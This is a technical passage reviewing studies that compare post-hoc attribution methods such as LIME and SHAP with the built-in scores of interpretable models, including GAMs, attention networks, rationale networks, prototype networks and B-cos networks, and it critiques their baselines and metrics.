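Carmichael and Scheirer also trained models on four real datasets: Boston (house prices), COMPAS (criminal reoffending), FICO (home equity loans) and MNIST (handwritten digits). On the first three they trained a GAM and a neural network that adds up the outputs of smaller networks. On MNIST they trained a convolutional network that processes each digit as separate pairs of pixels. The table gives each method's average cosine distance from the reference. This distance is one minus the cosine similarity, so 0 is a perfect match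 and 1 means no relationship.

| Dataset and model | LIME | SHAP | SHAPR | MAPLE | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| Boston, network | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 | – | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| COMPAS, network | 0.062 | 0.001 | – | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| FICO, GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 | – | 0.962 | 0.795 |
| FICO, network | 0.193 | 0.001 | – | 0.270 | 0.761 |
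| MNIST, network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

SHAP was nearly perfect on the tabular data. On MNIST, its error was about a third as long as the part of the attribution that points in the right direction, even though the distance was only 0.049. The MNIST images have 120 pixels after shrinking, so KernelSHAP again had to rely on a small sample of feature sets.

We can learn little about interactions from the tabular results. SHAP's overlap score was 0.979 on Boston, which is exactly what a 13-feature model would get with one curve per feature and only one pair term. The score was 0.971 on COMPAS and 0.659 on FICO. On MNIST it was 0.5, because every term covers two pixels.

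Different baselines also explain part of the gap between SHAP and the other methods. For a feature with no interactions, the partial dependence curve is the model's own curve plus a constant, and subtracting the curve's average gives the exact SHAP value. PDP and SHAP should therefore have done about equally well on Boston and COMPAS, where nearly all the terms have one feature. Carmichael and Scheirer describe a baseline correction for SHAP but none for PDP. PDP's scores include the average of every other term in the model, which probably explains most of its error.

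SHAP's correction uses the reference model's own mean contributions, which could make even a useless attribution look good. If a method returned all zeros, the correction would turn its scores into the mean contributions, which have a high cosine similarity with the reference whenever the terms vary little around large averages. The study doesn't report what score the means alone would get. SHAP's result for the Boston network's feature on the proportion of Black residents is harder to explain this way. Its typical error, relative to the spread of the true contributions, was 0.129, compared with 1.68 for SHAPR, 3.04 for LIME and 3.59 for MAPLE. Always predicting the mean would give an error of about 0.74 if the contributions were normally distributed, so SHAP clearly recovered how this feature's contribution varies.

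LIME did much better on the networks than on the GAMs. Carmichael and Scheirer convert LIME coefficients into contributions in a way that works only for straight lines, and they do not correct LIME's results for the constants in the model's terms. LIME's distance of 0.949 on the FICO GAM therefore does not show that it wrongly estimated how the output changes near each input.

### Why SHAP did well here and badly on logistic regression

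SHAP's near-perfect scores seem to contradict the average Spearman correlation of 0.212 that Rahnama and colleagues found for SHAP on logistic regression. A logistic regression is a simpler model than a GAM, so it should be easier to explain. The studies differed in several other ways:

| | Carmichael and Scheirer | Rahnama and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP baseline | Mean contributions added back | No correction, but numerical features standardised |
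| SHAP background | 100 points that summarise the data | Probably a point near the median |
| LIME mode | Numerical, converted to contributions | Probably binned |
| Agreement measure | Cosine and Euclidean distance | Mainly Spearman correlation of absolute scores |

Poor estimation by KernelSHAP does not explain this. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared KernelSHAP's output for a logistic regression with the exact SHAP values on the log-odds scale. The two had a Pearson correlation of 1.000 and differed by less than 0.000005, although KernelSHAP used only 400 sampled feature sets per input and a background of 25 points. Both used the same baseline, so the comparison tests the estimation separately from the definition of the attributions.

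Baselines account for most of the disagreement on numerical data. In the 2021 preprint of the logistic regression study, centring the features on the median removed about three-quarters of the gap between SHAP's score and a perfect one.

The choice of measure probably explains some of the rest, because an attribution with a cosine distance of 0.001 can still rank many minor features in the wrong order.

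One-hot coding, which gives every category its own column, makes both problems worse. Suppose 6 numerical features and 8 categorical ones become 100 columns. In any row, 86 of the category columns contain a zero and have a reference score of zero. SHAP gives these columns small nonzero scores, because the absence of a category also differs from the average. Even if SHAP ranked the other 14 columns perfectly and above these 86, its Spearman correlation with the reference scores would be only 0.60. The baseline mismatch would lower this further by shrinking the scores of common categories.

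These effects could plausibly produce the preprint's average of 0.281 on the 14 datasets with categorical features, but not the published version's 0.011. Columns containing a one should still tend to get larger SHAP scores than those containing a zero, which would keep the correlation positive. Categorical features also did not visibly worsen SHAP's results in Carmichael and Scheirer's study, where the COMPAS and FICO datasets both contain them.

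Binning may explain why LIME's results also differ between the studies, though it does not affect SHAP's. With binning off, LIME returns weights that usually rank features quite differently from contributions. Its average of 0.885 on linear regression therefore suggests that Rahnama and colleagues used the default binned mode. Carmichael and Scheirer turned binning off, and their conversion then penalised LIME on curved terms.

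The near-zero scores on categorical data and the rest of SHAP's shortfall on numerical data remain unexplained. Rerunning the published logistic regressions with the mean contributions added back would show how much of the problem comes from the baseline and how much from the code. Until then, the 0.212 result is weak evidence that SHAP fails on logistic regression.

### Explainable boosting machines and other additive models

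Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang, in *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, ran LIME and KernelSHAP on four kinds of model across ten datasets. They used a GAM without interactions, an EBM and a GAMI-Net (a neural network version of a GAM) with up to ten pair terms each, and a small neural network that consists of many linear pieces. For each model they compared feature rankings on 50 test inputs with a weighted Kendall's tau, which gives mistakes near the top more weight. These are the averages over the nine datasets on which all four models trained successfully:

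| Model | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| GAM | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| EBM | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| GAMI-Net | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Piecewise linear network | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that neither method is reliable enough for high-risk decisions. But KernelSHAP scored lowest on the GAM, where it should recover the centred curves almost exactly because the model has no interactions. On a dataset about toxicity to aquatic life, it scored −0.010 on the GAM and 0.747 on the EBM. A likely reason is that software for EBMs and GAMI-Nets normally centres each term on the training data, while software for ordinary GAMs may not. The paper doesn't describe any baseline correction or explain how pair terms were divided between features.

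On a German credit dataset, the agreement of LIME and SHAP with the piecewise linear network's reference scores fell as the number of linear pieces rose from 11 to 634. With 634 pieces, only 13% of LIME's top five features and 19% of SHAP's had the correct rank. The reference scores describe only the linear piece that contains the input, whereas LIME and SHAP also evaluate the model far outside it. Agreement would therefore fall as the pieces shrink, even if both methods made no errors.

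In September 2026, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues published a larger medical study, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They trained models on a US health survey of 442,067 respondents to identify those who had had a heart attack. They then ran KernelSHAP and LIME on their EBM and compared the results with the EBM's own global importances, which rank features over the whole population instead of for one person.

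KernelSHAP's Kendall's tau rose from 0.724 with 25 samples to 0.870 with 500. At 500 samples, it put about 93.5% of feature pairs in the right order. LIME's tau stayed near 0.626, or about 81% of pairs, regardless of the number of samples.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues take this to mean that KernelSHAP needs hundreds of samples to explain even a transparent model. However, the samples appear to be respondents, because the study uses the same scale for TreeSHAP, which computes its values from the structure of the trees and does not sample sets of features. If so, part of KernelSHAP's improvement came from averaging over more people, since a ranking from 25 people can differ from the population's even if every explanation is perfect.

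LIME's result is more worrying because extra samples did not help, but the set-up may have put LIME at a disadvantage. The researchers coded categories as whole numbers for LIME. If LIME treated the code for a person's state as a quantity, for example, it would have fitted a straight line through an arbitrary order. The researchers also slightly overstate the error when they write that LIME misidentified roughly half of the ten strongest features. The Jaccard overlap of 0.45 (shared features divided by distinct features across both lists) means LIME identified about six of the ten correctly.

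The study also compared the EBM's importances with TreeSHAP values for XGBoost, a separate boosted-tree model, and found a tau of 0.884. This comparison doesn't test whether TreeSHAP is faithful, because two models can be equally accurate and use the features differently. But it does provide a baseline for KernelSHAP, whose attributions for the EBM itself matched the EBM's ranking about as well, with a tau of 0.870. That agreement could therefore largely reflect patterns that any good model would learn from the survey.

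### Additive ranking models

Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues tested explanations of a neural ranking GAM in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*. The model scores each document for a search query by adding up the outputs of small networks, one per feature, with no interactions between features. They trained it on 100 features from a Yahoo dataset and explained the documents it ranked second and tenth for 20 queries.

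KernelSHAP and LIME did no better than random scores on rank-biased overlap, with all three at around 0.2. KernelSHAP had the same scores with 500 samples as with 5,000, which suggests that its estimates had already stabilized at 500. On a second measure, based on the overlap between the top features at every cut-off, KernelSHAP scored 1.96 for second-ranked documents, compared with 1.85 to 1.93 for random scores.

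The researchers' own variants of LIME did somewhat better on the second measure. One adds normally distributed noise to the document's features, and the other spreads its samples evenly over each feature's range. Both label a sample by whether it would outrank a chosen document. With 5,000 samples, the variants scored 2.44 and 2.46 on this measure for second-ranked documents, but their rank-biased overlap was still about 0.2.

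This model should be easy to explain with KernelSHAP, so the failure probably isn't caused by the method itself. For second-ranked documents, KernelSHAP, LIME and LIRME (a version of LIME for search) all often place features 2, 20, 58 and 89 in their top ten. None of these is among the ten features that most often appear at the top of the reference ranking. If the methods produced only noise, their top features would be unlikely to overlap like this.

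One possible cause is that some of the small networks have large constant outputs. These would put the same features at the top of the reference for nearly every document, but SHAP would subtract them. Centring the reference scores would test this. Another possible cause is that the code listed the features in a different order for the reference and the attributions. Changing one feature at a time and checking which small network responds would test that.

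## Comparisons with attention, rationale and prototype networks

Some neural networks also produce feature scores as part of a prediction, and researchers have compared post-hoc attributions with those too. The results are harder to interpret than for an additive model, because most of these scores don't add up to the output. When the two sets of scores disagree, either could be wrong, and research groups have drawn opposite conclusions from similar results.

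### What each network's scores describe

An attention network for text first turns the words into vectors called hidden states, one per position. It then gives each hidden state $h_t$ a weight $\alpha_t$. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and people often display them as a heatmap over the words. In a simple two-class model, the log-odds are

$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta\cdot h_t),$$

where $\theta$ holds the weights of the output layer. The contribution of position $t$ is the whole product, so the attention weight is only one factor in it. An attention weight of 0.6 contributes 0.06 if $\theta\cdot h_t$ is 0.1, but a weight of 0.1 contributes −0.2 if $\theta\cdot h_t$ is −2. Depending on the encoder, the part of the network that produces the hidden states, each one may also contain information from other words.

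In a rationale network, one part selects some of the words and another makes the prediction from those words alone, so the built-in score is a yes or no for each word.

A prototype network such as ProtoPNet processes an image through several layers and compares patches of the result with learned examples called prototypes. The final layer takes a weighted sum of the similarity scores, so the output is additive over prototypes but not over pixels. The built-in maps show where the image resembles each prototype, not how much each pixel added to the output.

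B-cos networks are the closest to additive models. Each layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, so for any one image the whole network reduces to a single list of weights. Multiplying each weight by its pixel value gives contributions that sum exactly to the output.

### Attention, gradients and deleted words

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two post-hoc scores on seven two-class text datasets, two question-answering datasets and a dataset of sentence pairs. The gradient score measures how fast the output changes with each word while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out score measures how much the output changes when a word is deleted. For every test input, they computed Kendall's tau between the attention weights and each score.

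Their main encoder was an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, so any hidden state can carry information from the whole text. They also tried a simpler encoder that processes each word in isolation. The table gives the average tau on five of the datasets, using class 0 where there are two classes.

| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
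| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN news questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI reasoning, two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

Jain and Wallace took the disagreement as evidence against the built-in score, concluding that attention weights largely fail to explain predictions. They acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth either, and that noise from unimportant words may have lowered tau. But noise alone would not explain why the two post-hoc scores agreed better with each other than with attention on nearly every dataset, or why agreement was much higher with the simple encoder.

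The formula for the log-odds explains the difference between the encoders. With the simple encoder and fixed attention, a word's gradient is its attention weight times a factor that depends only on the word, so the two lists are bound to be related. With an LSTM, changing one word also changes the hidden states at other positions. The weight on position $t$ can therefore be a poor measure of how much word $t$ mattered, even when it correctly reflects how the network used the hidden state at that position.

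In a second experiment, Jain and Wallace searched for very different attention weights that would leave the output almost unchanged. For one negative film review, the network put its highest weight on "waste", but they could move that weight to "was" and get the same output. They argued that the original heatmap therefore could not be the reason for the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each input, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests of their own on LSTMs:

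- They forced the attention weights to be equal. On two news datasets this hardly changed the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, which fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped both datasets because a network that does not need attention cannot show whether attention explains anything.
- They trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. Attention was stable on a dataset of short film reviews but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, where finding an alternative heatmap is therefore less surprising.
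- They gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes data, it reached an F1 score of 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights.
- They trained a second network to copy the first one's predictions with different attention weights. On IMDB it matched the original's F1 score while its attention differed by 0.405 on average, on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. This is a large difference, though smaller than Jain and Wallace had obtained by altering each input separately.

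The first test may explain the near-zero correlations on 20 Newsgroups, since the attention weights hardly mattered there. It cannot explain the low correlations in general, because AG News did not need attention either and had a tau of about 0.4. The third test shows that attention picks out words that are informative about the label, but not that the LSTM relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether people want a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their trained alternatives should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation.

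Later comparisons have given very different numbers, partly because they measure different things. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found a weighted tau as high as 0.88 between attention and the information that hidden states carry about the output. However, it averaged over the test set before computing the correlation and scored hidden states instead of words, so neither problem from the 2019 study applied. In image networks, *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) found a tau of only about 0.05 between attention and gradient-based maps, but a cosine similarity above 0.7 on the same images, which is not far above chance for lists of positive scores.

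*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied attention in a language model told not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention of 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it complied. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. The paper describes attention as a signal of where information is routed, which does not show whether the model uses that information.

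### A network that selects its evidence

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, used rationale networks to evaluate post-hoc methods. Separate networks predict ratings for the appearance, aroma and palate of beers from written reviews. Each network bases its prediction only on the words it selects, but the other words may still affect the prediction by influencing which words are selected.

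However, the selection itself can carry information. For example, the first part of the network might select only "very" whenever a review contains "very good", and the second part might have learned to give "very" a top rating. "Good" would then affect the rating without being selected. Camburu and colleagues call this a handshake. To rule it out, they fed the selected words back into the network and kept a review only if the network selected all of the same words again. For those reviews, removing every unselected word leaves the rating unchanged. Because the check removes these words all at once, it could still miss two whose effects cancel out.

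They also required at least one clearly relevant word, meaning a selected word that changed the rating by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 when removed. Together, the two filters left about 23% of the reviews for appearance, 12% for aroma and 20% for palate, so the results describe only a minority of the network's predictions.

An explainer made an error if it ranked any unselected word above a clearly relevant one. The most serious error was ranking an unselected word first. Camburu and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and L2X, which trains a separate model to pick a fixed number of important words. The table shows first the share of reviews with an unselected word in first place, then the share with any error.

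| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.2% / 24.4% | 14.8% / 32.1% | 2.9% / 13.9% |
| SHAP | 4.7% / 16.8% | 4.2% / 13.5% | 2.7% / 9.2% |
| L2X | 6.6% / 28.9% | 13.0% / 31.6% | 12.8% / 29.8% |

For palate, the paper also reports that SHAP ranked an average of 9.25 unselected words above a relevant one. This must be a mistake, because with errors in only 9.2% of reviews, an average that high would require a standard deviation of at least 29, but the paper gives 9.70.

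Camburu and colleagues interpret the errors as failures of the explainers, but they qualify this for LIME and SHAP, which do not aim to identify the words a network used on one input in isolation. In an example from their paper, a model returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For a review that calls a film both "nice" and "very good", the model returns 0.9 without checking for "nice". The exact Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". "Nice" receives a positive value because it would have raised the output if "very" or "good" had been missing. If a rationale network followed this rule and selected "very good", the test would count SHAP's correct answer as an error, since "nice" ranks above "very". The error rates for SHAP therefore include both estimation errors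 and disagreements caused by a different definition of importance, and the study doesn't separate them.

### Why a selected subset gives a weaker test

Unlike a full set of contributions, a selected subset of words doesn't determine the order, size or sign of every score. It doesn't rank the selected words against each other, and some of them may be irrelevant because training rewarded the network for choosing unbroken phrases.

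In a 130-word review, the network might select ten words, one of them clearly relevant. The test checks whether the explainer ranks the relevant word above each of the 120 unselected words, and whether its top-ranked word is one of the ten. This directly checks 120 of the 8,385 possible word pairs, or about 1.4%. An explainer could rank the relevant word first, order the other 129 at random, give every word the wrong sign and still pass.

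Camburu and colleagues describe their test as necessary but not sufficient. Its advantage is that it uses a real neural network trained on real text, whereas additive models may be too simple to expose some failures.

### Prototype maps on tissue images

In *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023) used prototype maps as the reference for evaluating eight post-hoc methods. The images came from PatchCamelyon, a set of 327,680 small pictures of lymph node tissue, some containing cancer. The researchers trained an ordinary image network and a ProtoPNet on each of three architectures. They used ten similarity measures to compare each post-hoc map with the maps of four prototypes, and ranked the methods on each measure. The table shows the methods' ranks averaged over the four prototypes, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst).

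| Method | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Vanilla gradient | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Deconvolution | 6.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4.6 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| GradientSHAP | 5.4 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| LIME | 5.9 | 6.9 | 5.0 |

Amorim and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad and occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the change in output, agree best with ProtoPNet, while LIME and deconvolution agree least. Deconvolution's poor result comes mostly from one architecture. It ranks in the top half on the other two, and GradientSHAP, a gradient-based relative of SHAP, agrees less with ProtoPNet overall than deconvolution does.

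This study does not meet the basic condition of a white box check, because the two sets of maps describe different networks. The post-hoc maps explain the ordinary network, while the reference comes from a separately trained ProtoPNet. The researchers point out that the paired networks gave the same label to 95% to 97% of images, but two networks can agree on a label and still rely on different parts of the image. The maps also measure different things, since a prototype map shows where the tissue resembles one prototype, even if that prototype had little weight in the decision, while a post-hoc map covers the whole prediction.

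Smoothness is another likely cause of the ranking. ProtoPNet's maps start at low resolution, and enlarging them to fit the image blurs them. Amorim and colleagues suggest that this favours SmoothGrad and occlusion, whose maps are less fine-grained than other methods' maps. A blurred, inaccurate map could therefore score higher than a sharp, accurate one.

### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, designed a network whose built-in scores sum to the output. An ordinary unit computes the weighted sum $w^\top x$. A B-cos unit first scales the weights to length 1, giving $\hat w$, and then computes

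$$\hat w^\top x\cdot|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}.$$

The second factor shrinks the output when the input and the weights point in different directions, and a larger $B$ shrinks it more. Training therefore has to align the weights with patterns in the input to get a large output, which makes the weights easier for people to recognise. The unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights $|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}\hat w$. Multiplying the weight matrices of all the layers gives one matrix $W(x)$ for the whole network, with $f(x)=W(x)\,x$.

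Built-in contributions that sum exactly to the output can still differ from the scores of an error-free post-hoc method. For example, a single unit with $\hat w=(1,0)$, $B=2$ and the input $(3,4)$ has a weighted sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so its output is 1.8. The built-in contributions are $(1.8,0)$. Exact SHAP values with a baseline of zeros are $(2.4,-0.6)$, which also sum to 1.8. The second feature gets a negative SHAP value because it lowers the output. If it were 0 instead of 4, the cosine would be 1 and the output would be 3.

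This example also contradicts part of *SIC* (2025), which builds an image classifier on B-cos layers. The paper argues that B-cos contributions satisfy several axioms, including that a feature must have a nonzero score if changing it alone changes the prediction. Changing the second feature here changes the prediction, but its score is zero. The built-in scores treat the weights as fixed, although the weights depend on the input.

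Böhle and colleagues compared the built-in maps with seven post-hoc methods, including LIME, on the same networks, rather than treating the built-in maps as a reference. Each test image was a three-by-three grid of pictures from different classes, and a map for one class scored well if its positive scores fell on that class's picture. The built-in maps beat every post-hoc method and came close to a perfect score. The test assumes that a network finds its evidence for a class inside that class's picture, which is plausible but not certain. The networks lost at most 1.9 percentage points of accuracy compared with ordinary versions, and one gained 0.6. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extended the design to transformers, and *B-cosification* (2024) converts existing networks to avoid training new ones from scratch.

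In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to BERT and two similar language models. They masked the words with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, averaging over different numbers of masked words. On a news dataset, the probability for the B-cos version of BERT fell by 64 percentage points with the built-in scores, 58 with LIME, 34 with attention and 16 with sampled Shapley values. For ordinary BERT, it fell by 44 points with sampled Shapley values.

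Shapley values measure the effect of removing words, so they should do reasonably well on a test that masks words. The drop from 44 to 16 suggests that the sampling or the baseline did not suit the converted network, though the paper doesn't investigate this. Wang and colleagues write that the built-in scores are consistently more faithful than post-hoc scores from either network. The one exception is on film reviews made by joining segments of different classes, where Shapley values on ordinary BERT placed 71.3% of their positive scores on the correct segment, compared with 70.3% for the built-in scores.

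### Language models with built-in concepts

Larger models have since moved the built-in scores from words to concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Just before the output layer, it rewrites the hidden state as a sum of labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. The output layer is linear, so the score $s_y$ for any output word $y$ splits exactly into the same terms:

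$$s_y=W_y\cdot(k+u+e)=W_y\cdot k+W_y\cdot u+W_y\cdot e.$$

Here $k$, $u$ and $e$ are the labelled, unlabelled and remaining parts of the hidden state, and $W_y$ holds the output weights for word $y$. Researchers could use these terms as reference scores for a post-hoc method that estimates concept importance, but not to grade LIME or SHAP on input words, because an ordinary transformer computes the concepts from the words.

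For input words, the model relies on integrated gradients, a post-hoc method, with the model's own mask symbol as the baseline. Training repeatedly hides words behind this symbol, so the model has learned to treat it as missing information. Only the two ends of the path from the mask to the word are familiar to the model, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as familiar. The points in between are blends of two word vectors, and these blends don't occur in training.

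### Deciding which score is wrong

A correlation has the same value whichever list of scores is the reference. Low agreement alone therefore doesn't establish Jain and Wallace's conclusion that attention is at fault, or Amorim and colleagues' conclusion that the post-hoc methods are.

Blaming the post-hoc method for a mismatch requires meeting three further conditions. Both sets of scores must come from the same network, there must be evidence beyond the network's reputation for interpretability that the built-in scores are faithful, and it must be known that the method would match those scores if it ran without error. Camburu and colleagues met the first condition and largely met the second by checking for handshakes, but they did not meet the third for LIME and SHAP. On short reviews, a researcher could compute exact Shapley values by trying every subset of words, then count only the errors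 that do not also appear in the exact values.

Blaming a disagreement on the built-in score requires evidence that the post-hoc scores describe the network better. Madsen and colleagues propose two conditions that can be used to test either kind of score. The scores should predict the effect of a change to the input, and the network should have been trained on inputs changed in that way. Deleting words may fail the second condition if the network was trained only on complete sentences.

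The agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores in Jain and Wallace's study is helpful but limited evidence, because both measure the effect of changing one word at a time. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", deleting either may have little effect, yet high attention weights on both could be correct. Deleting pairs of words and checking which scores predict the result would be a fairer test.

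A small change to each study would also narrow down the cause. In the attention study, replacing $\alpha_t$ with the full contribution $\alpha_t(\theta\cdot h_t)$ would show how much of the disagreement comes from the missing factor and how much from the LSTM's mixing of words. In the prototype study, the eight methods could explain one prototype's similarity score in the ProtoPNet itself. Both maps would then describe the same quantity in the same network.

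## Tests of whether built-in scores are faithful

How much evidence a researcher needs before treating built-in scores as faithful depends on how those scores relate to the output.

In linear models and GAMs, each built-in score is an exact term in the model's output sum and depends only on its own feature or group of features, so it is faithful by construction.

In some networks, the score is exact only for features that the network has learned internally. A prototype network adds up weighted similarities, but this sum doesn't show how the pixels produced each similarity. Self-explaining networks that learn their own concepts likewise don't show how the input produced each concept. Rationale selectors have the same limitation because, although the classifier receives only the selected words, an opaque network selects them.

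A model can also produce scores alongside its prediction without using them to make it. For example, a language model might answer a question and then list the words that mattered most. The list may be right, but it did not cause the answer because the model generated it afterward.

Scores that add up to the output are not necessarily exact terms. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from a linear model and use a neural network to compute new coefficients for each input, so that $f(x)=\sum_i\theta_i(x)\,x_i$. They remark that without further constraints this model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. For example, suppose that $\theta_1(x)=F(x)/x_1$ for some function $F$ and all the other coefficients are zero. The contributions are then $(F(x),0,\dots,0)$, which add up to the output whenever $x_1$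 is not zero. This attributes the whole output to the first feature, even if $F$ does not depend on it.

### Additive models that fit equally well

The scores of a GAM describe one trained model, and another GAM with almost the same accuracy can have very different scores. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.99, and the outcome is $x_1+x_2$ plus noise with a variance of 1. These three models are then nearly as accurate as each other:

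| Model | Mean squared error | Scores for the input (1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2$ | 1.00 | 1 and 0.9 |
| $2x_1$ | 1.02 | 2 and 0 |
| $2x_2$ | 1.02 | 0 and 1.8 |

All three sets of scores are faithful. In the model $2x_1$, changing $x_2$ alone never changes the output, so the score of zero for $x_2$ is correct, even though $x_2$ predicts the outcome as well as $x_1$. Similarly, when features are correlated, moving part of an effect from one curve to another barely changes the predictions on real data.

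This is why the reference scores must come from the same trained model that the post-hoc method explains. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, describe a related mistake in tests that delete a feature and retrain. If a model used only $x_1$, and a model retrained without it does equally well using only $x_2$, the test would wrongly indicate that $x_1$ had not mattered to the original model.

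### Learned concepts in self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's full design replaces the raw features with a small number of concepts, $h_i(x)$, which the network can learn for itself:

$$f(x)=\sum_i\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x).$$

To make the weights $\theta_i(x)$ behave like ordinary coefficients, they add a penalty to the training objective:

$$\Bigl\|\nabla f(x)-\sum_i\theta_i(x)\,\nabla h_i(x)\Bigr\|.$$

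By the product rule, the gradient of $f$ is $\sum_i\theta_i\nabla h_i+\sum_i h_i\nabla\theta_i$, so the penalty is the size of the second sum. The built-in scores leave out this sum, which is the part of the output's sensitivity that comes from changes in the weights. In the B-cos unit from the previous section, a feature that affected the output only through the weights got a score of zero. The penalty discourages such effects but doesn't eliminate them, because training trades it off against accuracy.

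The penalty also doesn't ensure that the concepts mean what they appear to mean. People interpret a concept by looking at the training images that activate it most strongly. For example, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a concept that seemed to represent diagonal strokes in handwritten digits.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, showed that this interpretation can fail. They trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on handwritten digits, then searched for small changes to an image that would alter its concepts but not its predicted label. In one case, they gave a 9 almost the same concept values as a 2 while the network still classified it as a 9. Across the test set, altered images were typically closer in concept values to an image of a different digit than unaltered images were to their nearest neighbour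 of the same digit, although the alterations hardly changed the weights.

The attack was similarly successful on PrototypeDL, which classifies digits by their distances from learned prototypes. For one image of a 2, the nearest prototype was a 2 at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, the nearest prototype was a 0 at a distance of 0.94, but the predicted label was still 2.

The attack allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3, a visible amount on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1. Zheng and colleagues showed that a concept's label is an unreliable guide to what in the image activated it. Their attack doesn't show that the scores misstate the sum, because the network still computes its output from the altered concepts by the same formula. Concept scores could still serve as the reference for a method that explains the final sum, but not for LIME or SHAP run on pixels.

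### Attention and rationales on altered data

Researchers can test built-in scores on data where they know which features the network must have used. Ordinary synthetic data doesn't guarantee this. Zhou and colleagues therefore assigned the labels at random, so nothing in the original data predicted them, and then edited each input according to its new label. Any network that does much better than chance must be using the edits.

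One test used 12,000 beer reviews in which every article ("a", "an" or "the") was changed to "the" if the review's label was positive and to "a" if it was negative. An LSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy, so if attention were a faithful measure of importance, nearly all of it should have been on the articles. They received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

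In two harder versions, the articles depended on the label in only one half of each review, while those in the other half all matched one another but were uninformative. The table gives the average share of attention over 11 training runs, with the share of words in brackets.

| Informative articles | On informative articles | On uninformative articles | On other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3% (7.9%) | – | 89.7% (92.1%) |
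| First half | 15.9% (4.1%) | 5.9% (3.8%) | 78.2% (92.1%) |
| Second half | 12.0% (3.8%) | 12.6% (4.1%) | 75.4% (92.1%) |

When the second half was informative, attention did not distinguish the useful articles from the useless ones. The results also varied greatly between runs. When the first half was informative, the share of attention on useful articles had a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. In one of those runs, attention went almost entirely to the useful articles, so a researcher who trained only that network would have concluded that attention works well.

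This is strong evidence that attention weights are poor measures of a word's importance in this kind of network. The weights might still correctly describe how the network combined its hidden states.

Rationale networks did much better. Zhou and colleagues trained two kinds, one with reinforcement learning and one with a smooth approximation to the yes-or-no selection, and set a target for the share of words to select. When all the articles were informative, both kinds selected almost exactly the right words at nearly every target. The exception was the smooth version at the lowest target, 7%, which tended to select the first few words of the review, including some articles.

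In the harder versions, both kinds selected almost only articles. However, the reinforcement-learning version often selected uninformative articles, which the classifier could ignore, and missed informative ones. So the selection contained the evidence the classifier needed, but also some words that were not evidence. A white box check would penalise a post-hoc method for correctly giving those extra words a score of zero.

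### Selectors that signal the answer

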